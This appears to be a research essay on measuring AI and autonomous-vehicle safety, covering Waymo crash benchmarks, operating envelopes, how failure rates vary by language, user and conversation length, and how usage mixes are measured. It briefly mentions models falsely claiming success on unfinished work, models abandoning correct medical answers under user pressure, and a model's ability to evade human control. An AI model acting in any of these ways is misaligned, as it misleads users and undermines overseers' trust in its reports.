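Streetsblog USA (2026) argues that human drivers are too low a standard, and that collision figures leave out Waymos that pass school buses, park in bike lanes or block emergency vehicles. It also cites a finding that Waymos spend nearly 15% more time driving around empty than Uber and Lyft cars do. A crash rate per mile doesn't account for extra miles, so if driverless taxis add traffic, total crashes will fall by less than the rate does.

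### What independent researchers found

The main outside study comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research group funded by auto insurers. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read the reports of 736 crashes involving level 4 vehicles from July 2021 to December 2024. They judged that a reasonable person would or might have reported only 22% of these crashes to the police.

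Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 1.28 such crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas. That is a 68% reduction (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%). The researchers excluded freeways but did not match neighborhoods or hours, so the estimate does not depend on the adjustments that favor Waymo. It still relies on Waymo's mileage figures, since no other operator publishes enough data. Teoh and Kidd had also worked with Waymo's researchers on a checklist for studies of this kind.

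The reduction was 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles but only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 3% higher than the human one, but that figure is based on two Waymo crashes. The San Francisco result shows how much the choice of human drivers for comparison can matter. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urbanized area, which includes Oakland, while Chen and colleagues used San Francisco County. The next table compares the Waymo rate from the IIHS study, 1.56 crashes per million miles, with each benchmark.

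| Human drivers in the comparison | Police-reported crashes per million miles | Waymo's rate is lower by |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco urbanized area, 2022–2024 | 2.40 | 35% |
| San Francisco County, 2022 | 5.86 | 73% |
| The same county, weighted to Waymo's locations | 8.08 | 81% |

This comparison is rough because the two teams used different years and sources. Still, the apparent benefit more than doubles even though Waymo's rate is the same in every row.

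*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage data. Single-vehicle crashes made up a much smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones (0.19 to 0.56 times the human share), and so did crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path (0.23 to 0.46 times). These figures cannot show whether driverless cars crash less often overall, and the result for turning crashes relies on a language model to interpret the crash reports.

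Jang also examined the effect of empty vehicles. Someone was hurt in 28% of the more severe driverless crashes, compared with 66% of the human ones. When the driverless car had someone inside, the figure was 44%, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that its injury figures include people outside its cars, and that airbag deployments, which do not depend on anyone being on board, fell by about as much as injuries.

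An earlier outside study, *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024), compared Waymo and its competitor Cruise with human ride-hail drivers in San Francisco. Waymo had a lower crash rate than the human drivers, and Cruise had a significantly higher one. Both fleets were small, with roughly a million driverless miles or fewer each. Even so, a low crash rate for one company's cars is weak evidence about another's in the same city.

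### Roads outside the ODD

None of these studies measures how Waymo's cars would do in conditions where they have not driven. Matching reweights human crash rates to fit the places and hours Waymo drives, so it cannot supply a Waymo crash rate for a snowy mountain road. The company's headline results also exclude freeways, where it has only limited mileage so far. *From Stoplights to On-Ramps* (Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues, 2025) provides human freeway benchmarks for use once Waymo has driven enough freeway miles.

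New cities are a less extreme case because many of their streets resemble those Waymo already uses. Data from Waymo's hub, which cover 271.3 million miles through June 2026, give some reason for optimism. The fleet's injury-crash rate ranged only from 0.52 to 0.86 per million miles across five cities, while the human benchmark, matched by place but not by hour, ranged from 1.95 to 6.71. But the percentage reduction varied from 65% in Los Angeles to 90% in San Francisco, mostly because the human rates differ so much. The overall reduction of 82% therefore depends on how Waymo divides its miles among cities. Teoh and colleagues also warn that their own results may not hold in future locations.

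Deaths are too rare for a firm conclusion even inside the ODD. The vehicles in the IIHS study had no fatal crashes, but human drivers in the same areas would be expected to have only about 1.1 in 50 million miles. A fleet with the same fatal crash rate as human drivers would have none over that distance about a third of the time.

Waymo's studies estimate how often people would crash if they drove where and when its fleet does. To estimate what would happen if its cars took over all human driving, researchers would instead have to weight the fleet's crash rates by the mix of roads, weather and hours in which people drive, but the fleet has no crash rates for much of that mix.

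## Why do general-purpose models have no operating envelope?

Waymo can list the roads, speeds and weather its cars are designed for because driving is one task, and engineers can measure most of the conditions that affect it. Developers of general-purpose models cannot easily write such a list. They don't decide how each customer will use the model, and they have no agreed way to measure how one request differs from another. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that the lack of an operating envelope makes the risks of these models "intractable" to evaluate, because the models have too many possible applications. She points out that aviation regulators certify particular aircraft designs and have no procedure for approving a "generic" vehicle.

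### No fixed purpose

Engineers usually start with a system's purpose when they define its operating envelope. The European Union's AI Act defines an AI system's "intended purpose" as the use its provider intends, "including the specific context and conditions of use", as described in the provider's instructions, advertising and technical documents. The European Commission's *Article 3*, which reproduces the Act's definitions, also defines a system's performance as its ability to achieve that purpose. Someone can therefore test, at least in principle, how well a tool sold for ranking job applications does so.

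The definition of a general-purpose model depends on the range of tasks the model can do competently, "regardless of the way the model is placed on the market", and mentions no purpose. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, summarizes the law as regulating AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities.

But a chatbot built on such a model is a system, so someone has to determine its purpose. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) sets out the view that the user determines it by choosing the task. On that view, an employer who used a general chatbot to screen applicants could take on a provider's legal duties. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) put more responsibility on the company that supplies the chatbot. If the company's materials present the chatbot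 as broadly applicable and do not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as part of its intended purpose. A sentence in the terms of service would not be enough to exclude hiring if the company advertised the chatbot for that use.

These guidelines are a draft and would not be binding even when final. The National Law Review reports that an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in employment, education and credit assessment, to December 2027. If the Commission's reading prevails, providers will have to narrow the stated uses of their products in all their materials or meet the high-risk requirements. Narrowing a product's uses would bring it closer to having an operating envelope.

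US law on medical devices also starts from intent. The eCFR's *§ 801.4 Meaning of intended uses* defines intended use by the "objective intent" of whoever is legally responsible for the labeling. Regulators can infer this intent from claims, the device's design or how the company distributes it. Knowledge that customers use a device in an unadvertised way can also be evidence of intent, but it is not enough by itself when the device is already lawfully on the market and health care providers are using it that way. Under the eCFR's *§ 801.5 Medical devices; adequate directions for use*, directions must allow an ordinary person to use the device safely for its intended purposes, and they may be inadequate if they omit some of those purposes.

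A general chatbot can do similar work even if no one has declared it a medical device. When advisers to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) discussed generative AI for mental health in November 2025, the chair limited the meeting to devices intended to diagnose, treat or prevent mental-health conditions (FDA, 2025). This excluded widely available chatbots, although someone in distress might type the same message into either kind of product. In September 2026, MedTech Dive reported that no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way.

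### No scale for kinds of request

Speed and load are quantities, so engineers can order their values from low to high. If a wing can bear 2.5 times the airplane's weight, it can also bear twice the airplane's weight. Some features of AI use are quantities too, such as the length of a conversation or the number of actions an agent takes. But the kind of request is not a quantity, so someone has to invent the categories and decide where each one ends.

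Khlaaf's proposed categories show how difficult this is. She gives 17 examples of application domains, as well as categories for users, interfaces, protected characteristics and assets. A question about whether an employer may ask about a worker's depression could belong to "law", "human health" or "opportunity and livelihood". Khlaaf accepts that some categories overlap and encourages organizations to add their own. That is reasonable for one company's risk assessment, but two companies with different categories could not easily compare their failure rates.

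If everyone did agree on the 17 domains, along with five kinds of user and three kinds of product, there would be 255 combinations to test. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate in one combination is below 1 in 10,000, a developer needs about 30,000 independent test conversations without a failure. All 255 combinations would need about 7.65 million. A large developer could run that many, though checking the answers would be much harder than generating them. The result would be valid only if the test conversations in each combination resembled the real ones.

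Airplane engineers avoid much of this work because they can infer how an airplane will behave between the points they have tested. AI developers have no comparably reliable theory. As Khlaaf puts it, the design of a machine-learning model determines how it learns but not what it learns. If a model answers questions about adult doses of a medicine well, that is some evidence that it will also do well on children's doses, but nobody can calculate how strong that evidence is.

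### Information that never reaches the model

A nurse checking a chart and a frightened patient may ask in the same words how much of a medicine is dangerous. Suppose 10,000 people ask this on one service, 50 of them are at risk of harming themselves, and a full answer contributes to an injury in 2% of those 50 cases. That is one injury per 10,000 answers. On another service, where 1,000 of every 10,000 people asking are at risk, the same answer would contribute to 20 injuries per 10,000 answers. Dividing requests more finely by wording would not separate the people at risk from the others. Refusing to answer would prevent these injuries, but on the first service it would also turn away 9,950 people who were not at risk.

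Some of the missing information does reach the model. A long conversation may reveal that the user is 14, and a hospital can tell the model that everyone using its service is a clinician. But users can lie about their age or profession, and the model often cannot check. An automated car, by contrast, can measure rain directly with its sensors. Even a truthful and complete description of the user would leave out what that person does after reading the answer, which may determine whether anyone gets hurt.

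### One model in many products

A company that builds a product on a model can write its own instructions, connect the model to tools and add filters. A tutoring service might tell the model not to give away homework answers, while a coding service lets the same model edit files and run programs. Misreading a request may waste a student's time in the first product and delete a customer's data in the second. A failure rate for one product therefore does not apply to the other, even though both use the same model.

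Medical regulators already face this problem. The FDA noted in 2024 that a generative AI medical device may send queries to a model that is not itself a medical device. Applied Clinical Trials (2026), reporting on the agency's August 2026 discussion paper, adds that outside developers of these models vary in how much they reveal about training and evaluation. It also lists uncertainty about the bounds of a device's intended use as a risk, so even a product with a declared medical purpose may not have clear limits.

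In aviation, the FAA approves the airplane and engine combination for long flights, and separately approves the airline flying it. With AI, the model's developer knows most about the model, while the company selling the product may know more about its users. Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, recommend giving each risk-management task to the organizations with the information and ability to do it. They ask model developers to identify reasonably foreseeable uses and misuses, but say that applications in particular industries may need further guidance. This division of work is sensible, but it can leave nobody with enough information to define an operating envelope for the finished product.

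### Usage policies and system cards as partial envelopes

Usage policies and operating limitations both forbid some uses, but usually for different reasons. An airplane's manual forbids flying above a certain speed because the manufacturer has not shown that the airplane is safe at higher speeds. A usage policy might forbid fraud because fraud is harmful, even if the model writes fraudulent letters well. A policy might also permit tax questions without anyone having measured how often the model answers them correctly.

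Some policy clauses come closer to an operating limit. For example, a rule that a qualified professional must review medical advice before a patient receives it sets a condition of use as well as a purpose. The rule would be more useful with evidence of how many errors the professionals catch. In its draft guidelines, the Commission similarly calls for limitations that are clear, concrete and consistent across all of a provider's materials.

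System cards contain the measurements that policies lack. The coding test in OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra, for example, has fairly definite conditions: the users are the company's own employees, and the test has a particular kind of task and method of grading. That result and the card's scores for simulated mental health conversations help describe where the model works well, but neither marks a boundary at which its performance becomes unacceptable. A hospital could not use the coding result to decide which questions from patients to allow.

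OpenAI's tests on deliberately difficult conversations are a little more like tests near the edge of an operating envelope, because a model that does well on hard cases will probably do well on easier ones of the same kind. But the people choosing the cases have to know what makes a conversation hard for the model, and an ordinary-looking request may expose a flaw they did not anticipate.

Product settings can supply more of the missing limits. An airline could restrict its chatbot to baggage questions, remove its access to customer accounts and transfer everything else to an employee. That product would have a reasonably clear operating envelope, even though the model itself would not. Age limits and disabled tools provide some limits in broader products. With good tests for each permitted use, a company could define much of an envelope without settling every question about categories.

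The main drawback of banning all untested uses is that it would make the models less general, and generality is much of the reason people want them. Someone may use the same assistant to translate a letter, repair a spreadsheet and understand a diagnosis. No developer will have tested every such task, so a ban would rule out many useful ones. Airlines lose relatively little by staying inside the flight envelope, because their passengers rarely need the airplane to do anything else. A strict rule therefore makes more sense for medicine doses than for birthday poems, where an error does little damage.

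### Is safety a property of the model?

*AI safety is not a model property*, a March 2024 essay in AI Snake Oil by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that most questions about AI safety have no meaningful answer without a specified context. Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal emails a victim a link to a malicious page. The email may look like any other message about an urgent deadline, and the model never receives the page, which is the harmful part. So a model could reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that defenses against misuse should mostly be outside the model, for example in email scanners and website blocklists.

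They make exceptions for content that is harmful regardless of how it is used, such as AI-generated child sexual abuse material. They originally listed nonconsensual intimate images too, but changed this after a reader objected that a model cannot determine whether the person depicted consented. Developers can still refuse all requests for such images, which restricts users much less than refusing all requests for emails.

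The essay is mostly about misuse, and it says that its argument applies less strongly to accidents and bias. It also says that studying models makes sense when the concern is overreliance on flawed legal or medical advice. The argument is therefore a good reason to state the context of a safety claim, but it does not make tests of the model itself useless.

Cullen (2024) replies in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that some safeguards belong in the model and others in the product or its surroundings, so developers have to judge each case. This is mainly a claim about where to intervene. Another reply is that some properties of a model carry over from one setting to another. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) contrast two kinds of safety in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*. Engineers assess "downstream" safety in a context of use, while "upstream" safety covers matters such as a model's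 ability to evade human control. If a model lacks some dangerous ability, it should lack it in every product unless someone supplies that ability through tools or further training.

A model's dispositions may also carry over from one use to another. A model that learned during training to claim success on unfinished work might do so for a programmer, a lawyer and a biologist. Barrett and colleagues list correlated failures across high-stakes uses as a risk of general-purpose models, and such failures are plausible because the products share a model. The FAA relied on similar reasoning when it used engine shutdown rates from shorter routes to approve longer ones. The consequences can still differ, because a false claim of success may matter more in a hospital than in a hobbyist's program.

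A consistent disposition would not be enough to make a product safe either. Khlaaf distinguishes a system that does what its designers intended from one that avoids harming people, since a system can meet its specification and still cause harm. A general disposition can also appear at different rates in different tasks. A model might overclaim success in 1 of 10 long coding tasks and 1 of 1,000 short translations. The tendency would belong to the model, but its average rate would depend on the mix of tasks.

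## How much do AI failure rates differ between users, tasks and settings?

Recent studies have found that one model failed about 13 times as often in one kind of use as in another, while other models failed at nearly the same rate in both. The clearest way to compare two groups is to divide the higher failure rate by the lower one. Success rates can make a large difference look small. A model that succeeds 98% of the time with one group and 90% with another fails five times as often with the second. A large ratio doesn't show whether the people, their tasks or the researchers' methods produced it.

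### Medical advice with and without a patient

The largest difference comes from a randomized experiment. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 UK adults medical scenarios written by doctors. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose a course of action, from staying home to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

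When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios directly, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. The failure rate was therefore about 13 times as high for people using the models (more than 65.5%) as for the models alone (5.1%). For choosing the right course of action, it was only about 1.3 times as high, because the models alone were wrong in 43.7% of cases.

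A relevant condition came up in about 69% of the conversations. People using the models scored roughly 60 percentage points lower than the models alone. So about 26 of those points were lost because no relevant condition came up, and the rest because participants left out one that had come up. Participants had little to help them choose among the models' suggestions, which averaged 2.2 conditions per conversation and were correct only 34% of the time. The conditions participants finally listed were correct only slightly more often, at 39%.

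Users caused part of the problem by leaving out symptoms. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message gave only partial information. But the models also gave inconsistent advice. Two participants described the symptoms of a brain hemorrhage in very similar words, and one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) argues that most medical tests skip the stage at which doctors turn a patient's account into a well-described case by taking a history. In an older outpatient study that the paper cites, the diagnosis a doctor reached from the referral letter and the history matched the final one in 66 of 80 new patients. A benchmark that supplies a complete case doesn't test whether a model can take that history.

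Bean and colleagues also checked whether tests without human participants would have predicted the result. The models scored above 80% on some sets of medical exam questions, while participants using the models scored below 20% on the matching tasks. Simulated patients, played by a language model, scored better than the real participants and only weakly predicted their results.

All three chatbot models are now old, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing symptoms. The participants were also acting out a written scenario, not describing their own pain. Still, the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. A reader who saw only the 94.9% figure would have expected the chatbot users to do better.

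### Fluency, education and experience

Differences between users look much smaller when researchers score only the model's reply. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) found in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* that three leading models of the time gave less accurate answers to users with less education, weaker English or origins outside the US. Newer work has tried to measure how much the user's writing contributes to these gaps.

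Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, had a model translate real Chinese requests for writing help into English at different levels of fluency. They gave 5,000 of these prompts to 34 open-weight models, and another model scored the replies from 1 to 5. A one-point improvement in one aspect of fluency, on a four-point scale, was associated with a reply score 0.04 to 0.14 points higher. If the effect is linear, going from the worst level to the best on one aspect adds 0.12 to 0.42 points.

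The researchers consider this substantial, since making a model ten times larger adds only about 0.21 points. Someone who writes poorly in several respects would also lose more than these figures suggest. But we can't convert an average quality score into a ratio of failure rates, because a drop of 0.2 points could mean slightly worse replies for everyone or a few very bad ones. One aspect of fluency, "content", also covers how well the writer develops an idea, so part of the effect may come from the request itself rather than the English.

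Experience with a chatbot makes a modest difference too. In the March edition of its Economic Index, a series on how people use its Claude models, Anthropic (2026) found that people who had signed up at least six months earlier succeeded about 5 percentage points more often than newer users. If newer users failed in 40% of conversations, for example, experienced users would fail in 35%, so newer users' failure rate would be about 1.1 times as high.

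Some of that gap comes from what people ask for. The gap shrank to about 3 points when Anthropic compared users within the same narrow kind of task, and was 4 points after also adjusting for the model, country and type of use. Experienced users may have learned to write better requests, or people who got poor results may have given up before six months. Claude judged whether each conversation succeeded, so the result also depends on Claude judging both groups equally well. Gans predicts that when tasks vary in many ways, even sophisticated users are slow to learn where a model is reliable.

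### What people ask for

The January edition of the Economic Index (Anthropic, 2026) found that in real conversations from November 2025, Claude succeeded at most tasks but did worse on those that would take a person longer.

Differences in failure rates between tasks in real traffic are hard to attribute to the tasks alone, because people choose different models for different work. Anthropic found that users picked Opus, its most capable class of model at the time, for 34% of software developers' tasks and 12% of tutors' tasks. If tutoring had a higher failure rate than software development, the reason might be that people use weaker models for it more often.

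A test can avoid this by asking the same products different questions. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good did so before the US midterm elections of November 2026, using questions that people commonly type into Google. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports that in an October sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were outdated or wrong on a stated fact. Across all the election questions, including those about candidates and their policies, 5.1% of answers contained a clear factual error. The first rate is about 2.7 times the second, although the two definitions of an error differ slightly. Voting rules differ by state and change between elections, so old information does more damage to answers about how to vote than to answers about a candidate's biography.

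### English and Spanish

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism and disinformation, ran a more controlled comparison of languages. In *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) asked six models the same 150 ordinary voter questions about voting in ten states, in both English and Spanish. The table shows how often the answers were incomplete, outdated or wrong.

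| Model | English | Spanish | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 11% | 18% | 1.7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 16% | 36–40% | about 2.4 |
| Grok 4.3 | 34% | 44% | 1.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36% | 50% | 1.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 37% | 60% | 1.6 |
| Muse Spark | 39% | 62% | 1.6 |
| All six | 29% | 45% | 1.6 |

Switching to Spanish added 7 percentage points to GPT-5.5's failure rate and 23 to Muse Spark's, but the ratio of the Spanish failure rate to the English one was almost the same for both models. A better model can therefore fail less often for both groups of voters and still fail about 1.7 times as often for those who ask in Spanish. Gans describes the same pattern in theory, where doubling a model's coverage of a subject shortens its long and short gaps in the same proportion. The ratios for single models are rough because they come from few bad answers, about 16 in English and 27 in Spanish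 for GPT-5.5.

All six models ranked in the same order in English and Spanish. A Spanish-language voter group could have used the English results to choose the best model, but not to predict how often that model would fail in Spanish.

Many of these failures were omissions, such as a missing deadline. The share of answers that were outdated or wrong was 12% in English and 18% in Spanish, a ratio of 1.5. When the researchers asked leading questions based on false claims about elections, the models rejected the claims about equally often in both languages. The models' performance in the two languages therefore differed more in detailed local knowledge than in how often they contradicted the user.

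In the comparison that Gardner reports, 32% of Spanish voting questions got a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English. The Spanish rate is 2.3 times the English one, but a refusal may do less harm than a wrong answer, since it may send a voter to an official website, while a wrong date may cause someone to miss the vote. *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture* (2026) found worse replies in Hindi, Swahili and Hebrew than in English, Chinese and Brazilian Portuguese. To check that the model scoring the replies wasn't just biased against Hindi, the researchers translated some replies between Hindi and English. Those written in English and translated into Hindi scored better than those written in Hindi and translated into English, so the original replies did differ in quality.

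### Longer conversations

A model that answers a question correctly may abandon its answer when the user suggests a different one. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*, tested 17 models on three sets of medical questions. They first showed each model all the answer options at once, then introduced the wrong options one at a time and asked it to keep its answer or switch. One wrong switch counted as a failure for the whole conversation.

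The risk of accepting a wrong suggestion adds up over a conversation, as the risk of failure per reply does. A model that accepts 10% of wrong suggestions will reject three in a row only about 73% of the time. On one question set, 14 of the 17 models scored lower at the end of a conversation than when given the same questions in a single message, and accuracy fell by an average of 16.4 percentage points.

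The researchers also removed the correct option, so that the model should have answered "none of the above" and kept that answer. On the same question set, correct "none of the above" answers fell by 32.4 points on average, twice the loss in ordinary accuracy. On difficult cases from medical journals, GPT-5.2, the newest model in the study, lost 2.3 points of ordinary accuracy but 29.5 points of correct "none of the above" answers. Models that abandoned "none of the above" often accepted right and wrong suggestions at nearly the same rate. A patient who keeps proposing diagnoses could therefore lead a model to accept a wrong one, even if the model does well on ordinary questions.

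*ThReadMed-QA* (2026) also found that scores fell after the first answer, using real threads of questions from patients, who do not always suggest a wrong diagnosis at every turn. GPT-5's score fell from 75.2 out of 100 on the first answer to 59.0 on the third, and GPT-4o's fell from 58.2 to 50.2. GPT-5's shortfall from a perfect score grew 1.7-fold and GPT-4o's grew 1.2-fold. GPT-5 still scored higher on the third answer, but its lead had roughly halved.

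Other studies report much larger changes, partly because their tasks get harder as the conversation continues. In *Residual Drift Dominates Contradiction in Multi-Turn Constraint Reasoning* (2026), models had to satisfy a growing set of conditions. The error rate of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b rose from 7% at the first turn to 60% at the tenth, almost nine times as high. Much of that increase comes from the task, since an answer at turn ten has more conditions to violate. *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026) tested six models over eight rounds of changing requirements, and in 40% to 73% of tasks the code lost some behavior that had been correct. Most models had their largest losses at the second or third turn, so the problem can appear even in short conversations.

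*Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) separated conversation length from task difficulty by giving models the same information either in one message or in pieces, using questions that require several facts. Models did worse when the information came in pieces, even when they could look up documents, and a highly capable model could lose its whole advantage. Conversation length can therefore change which model is best as well as how often each one fails.

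### Different products and different tests

The choice of product can matter more than the choice of language. Gardner reports that in the nonprofit's October sample, answers about voting were wrong or outdated one time in three for Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT, which makes Claude's rate about 3.3 times ChatGPT's. A smaller share of answers, 5.9% across all seven products, could have led a voter to miss a deadline, turn up on the wrong day or skip a required step.

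de la Fuente and colleagues had found almost the same ratio in June, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 failing 3.4 times as often as GPT-5.5 in English. They tested the models that each company offered free by default, so some of the gap may reflect which model a company gives to people who don't pay.

The way researchers reach a model may also affect the result. de la Fuente and colleagues tested five of the six models through developer interfaces, which programmers use to build products. They switched on web search to imitate ordinary use, but warn that these interfaces may lack the instructions, filters and election safeguards of the consumer apps. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that the company's safeguards pointed people to reliable sources. If some of those safeguards work only in Anthropic's own app, a test through the developer interface would make Claude look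 worse than it is for most voters. The test might still be accurate for a voter using another company's product built on Claude. Asking the same questions through both routes on the same day would show the size of the effect.

Accurate answers to election questions matter more near an election. Anthropic reports that on Election Day, more than 5% of US conversations on Claude.ai were about elections or voting.

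The test itself can change a failure rate as much as the product does. In May 2026, Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* reported a study by Forum AI in which nearly 36% of chatbots' answers about elections contained a factual error. That is 2.6 times the 13.9% in the October test of voting questions. The questions, models and dates all differed, so these figures don't show whether chatbots improved. The definition of failure matters too, as it did in OpenAI's coding test. The failure rate that de la Fuente and colleagues found for English drops from 29% to 12% if incomplete answers don't count as failures, and to 6% if outdated ones don't either.

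Comparisons between models may carry over to other uses better than the rates themselves, because every model in a study faces the same questions and definitions. *Not What, But How* (2026) found that three models kept largely the same order across countries and topics, though it measured style, such as how humanlike the replies sounded, rather than failures. Rankings can also change. Of the three models Bean and colleagues tested, Command R+ was the worst at naming medical conditions when tested alone, but it mentioned a relevant condition most often in conversations with participants, though its lead was too small to be certain.

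### Which differences could change a safety decision?

A difference between groups matters if it can push a failure rate past an acceptable limit. Suppose all the tested use has the same failure rate, and a share *s* of the use then moves to a group that fails *k* times as often. The average is multiplied by

1 + s(k − 1)

Suppose also that the measured failure rate is half the acceptable limit. With the average Spanish-to-English ratio of 1.6, moving a tenth of the use into Spanish raises the average failure rate by only 6%, and an entirely Spanish service stays under the limit. With Gemini's ratio of about 2.4, an entirely Spanish service would exceed it. With a ratio of 13, like the one between real people describing medical cases and the complete cases, moving one use in 12 to the kind that fails more often would double the average and bring it to the limit.

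By this standard, the medical experiment clearly changes the conclusion. Only people use a public health chatbot, so the 5.1% failure rate of the models alone doesn't describe any of its use. The findings on long conversations could also reverse a decision, particularly if the safety claim is that a model will refuse to endorse a wrong diagnosis. An accuracy test of GPT-5.2 would have missed most of that problem. Two separate tests found a threefold difference between products, which is large enough to affect an election office's choice of chatbot to recommend.

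A user's experience probably affects the failure rate too little to matter unless the rate is already close to the limit. The same may be true of fluency, but rare, serious errors could increase by more than average quality scores suggest. None of these ratios measures how much more often a model fails people in crisis.

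## How can the real mix of uses be measured?

Companies that run chatbots have records of most of what people type into them, but their staff couldn't read millions of private conversations, and few users would want them to. Most measurements of the use mix therefore use language models to sort conversations into categories. Outside researchers do the same with conversations that people have agreed to share. Published percentages for what sounds like the same use can differ severalfold, mainly because each study counts something different.

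### How Clio groups conversations

Anthropic built a tool called Clio to study how people use Claude without having its staff read their conversations. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works:

1. Clio draws a random sample of conversations.
2. A small language model reads each conversation and records attributes such as the language and the task. Its instructions tell it to leave out names and other identifying details.
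3. Another model converts each task description into a list of numbers, so that descriptions with similar meanings get similar numbers. A standard algorithm then groups the conversations whose numbers are close together.
4. Clio discards any group with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
5. A larger model reads a sample of descriptions from each remaining group, along with similar ones from outside it, and writes a title and a short summary.
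6. A final model removes any group whose summary contains private information.

Clio then arranges thousands of small groups under broader headings. Analysts see the summaries and the size of each group. Because nobody chooses the groups in advance, Clio can find unanticipated uses, such as having Claude run a fantasy role-playing game. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49 at 2024 prices.

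To test Clio, the researchers had Claude write 19,476 artificial conversations in 15 languages on known topics. Clio sorted 94% of them correctly into 20 broad categories, compared with 5% for random guessing. It was 84% accurate on artificial conversations about harmful subjects, partly because some of those categories overlapped. Staff also checked 200 real conversations and judged 96% of Clio's summaries accurate.

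These tests measured how well Clio, now called Anthropic Insights, identifies topics. Anthropic warns in its *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) that the tests do not cover questions about Claude's behavior or users' emotions. The 94% figure is therefore little help in judging an estimate of how many users are in distress.

To test Clio's privacy protections, Tamkin and colleagues had a model look for details that could identify a person or a small group. It found them in about 10% of raw conversations, 1.5% of conversation summaries and none of the group summaries. In 2026, privacy researchers at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the groups Anthropic was about to publish, and failed. However, in *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) extracted private details from a local copy of Clio, so its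 layers of protection do not formally guarantee privacy.

### OpenAI's fixed categories

In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) used language models to sort ChatGPT messages into a list of topics chosen in advance. Software first removed identifying details from the messages, and according to Harvard's account, no member of the research team saw what users had written. Practical guidance, information seeking and writing made up nearly 80% of use.

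OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* describes the sample as 1.5 million conversations. *What ChatGPT Users Want* more specifically describes it as 1.58 million messages, which the researchers drew at random from over 1.1 million conversations. They classified messages because many people keep one conversation going indefinitely and change subjects within it.

A fixed list of uses makes it easier to compare countries and months. OpenAI now regularly publishes figures for its individual plans, and in *ChatGPT's expanding world of work* (2026) it released data on 165 work activities in nearly 100 countries. But a fixed list can hide uses its authors did not expect. Another paper called *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) analyzed 202,590 conversations donated by 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. It found local uses, such as religion and earning money online, that a fixed list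 would put under generic headings.

Two runs of Clio on the same conversations produce different groups, so a difference in size between two groups may be partly due to chance. Anthropic recommends fixed categories for measuring how common a use is, and Clio's groups for seeing what each category contains.

### The day and hour of the sample

Anthropic's earlier Economic Index reports each used a seven-day sample. For its June 2026 report, Anthropic began sampling some conversations every day. Across Claude's chat product and Cowork, in which Claude carries out longer tasks, personal use made up about 35% of conversations on weekdays and just under 50% on weekends.

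Tax conversations were eight times as common on April 14, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May. If Anthropic had sampled only the week of the deadline, it would have greatly overestimated how much tax help Claude gives over a year. The mix also varies by time of day, with requests for recipes 2.3 times as frequent at 6 p.m. as on average.

### Conversations that people share

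The largest of these sources is independent of the companies. For Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt*, 73,852 people in the US shared their ChatGPT conversations from July 2025 to June 2026. The published figures cover 65,689 adults and 3.4 million conversations. A language model assigned each conversation a main subject from a list of 28, based on the person's side of it. Health was the largest subject, at 10.2%.

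The researchers know something about the panel's members, so they can compare groups. They found, for example, that mothers asked about a child's health 2.6 times as often as fathers. Chatterji and colleagues, by contrast, had to infer users' gender from their names. However, people who agree to share a year of conversations, as the panel's members did, may use ChatGPT differently from people who refuse.

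WildChat is a set of chatbot conversations from people who got free access in exchange for letting researchers collect them. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) uses a version that covers April 2023 to July 2025. Anyone can read the conversations, which makes WildChat useful for testing classifiers and, as a later section explains, for forecasting failures. However, its mix of uses is unusual. Tamkin and colleagues found that a large share of its users wanted help writing prompts for the image generator Midjourney.

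### One use, several shares

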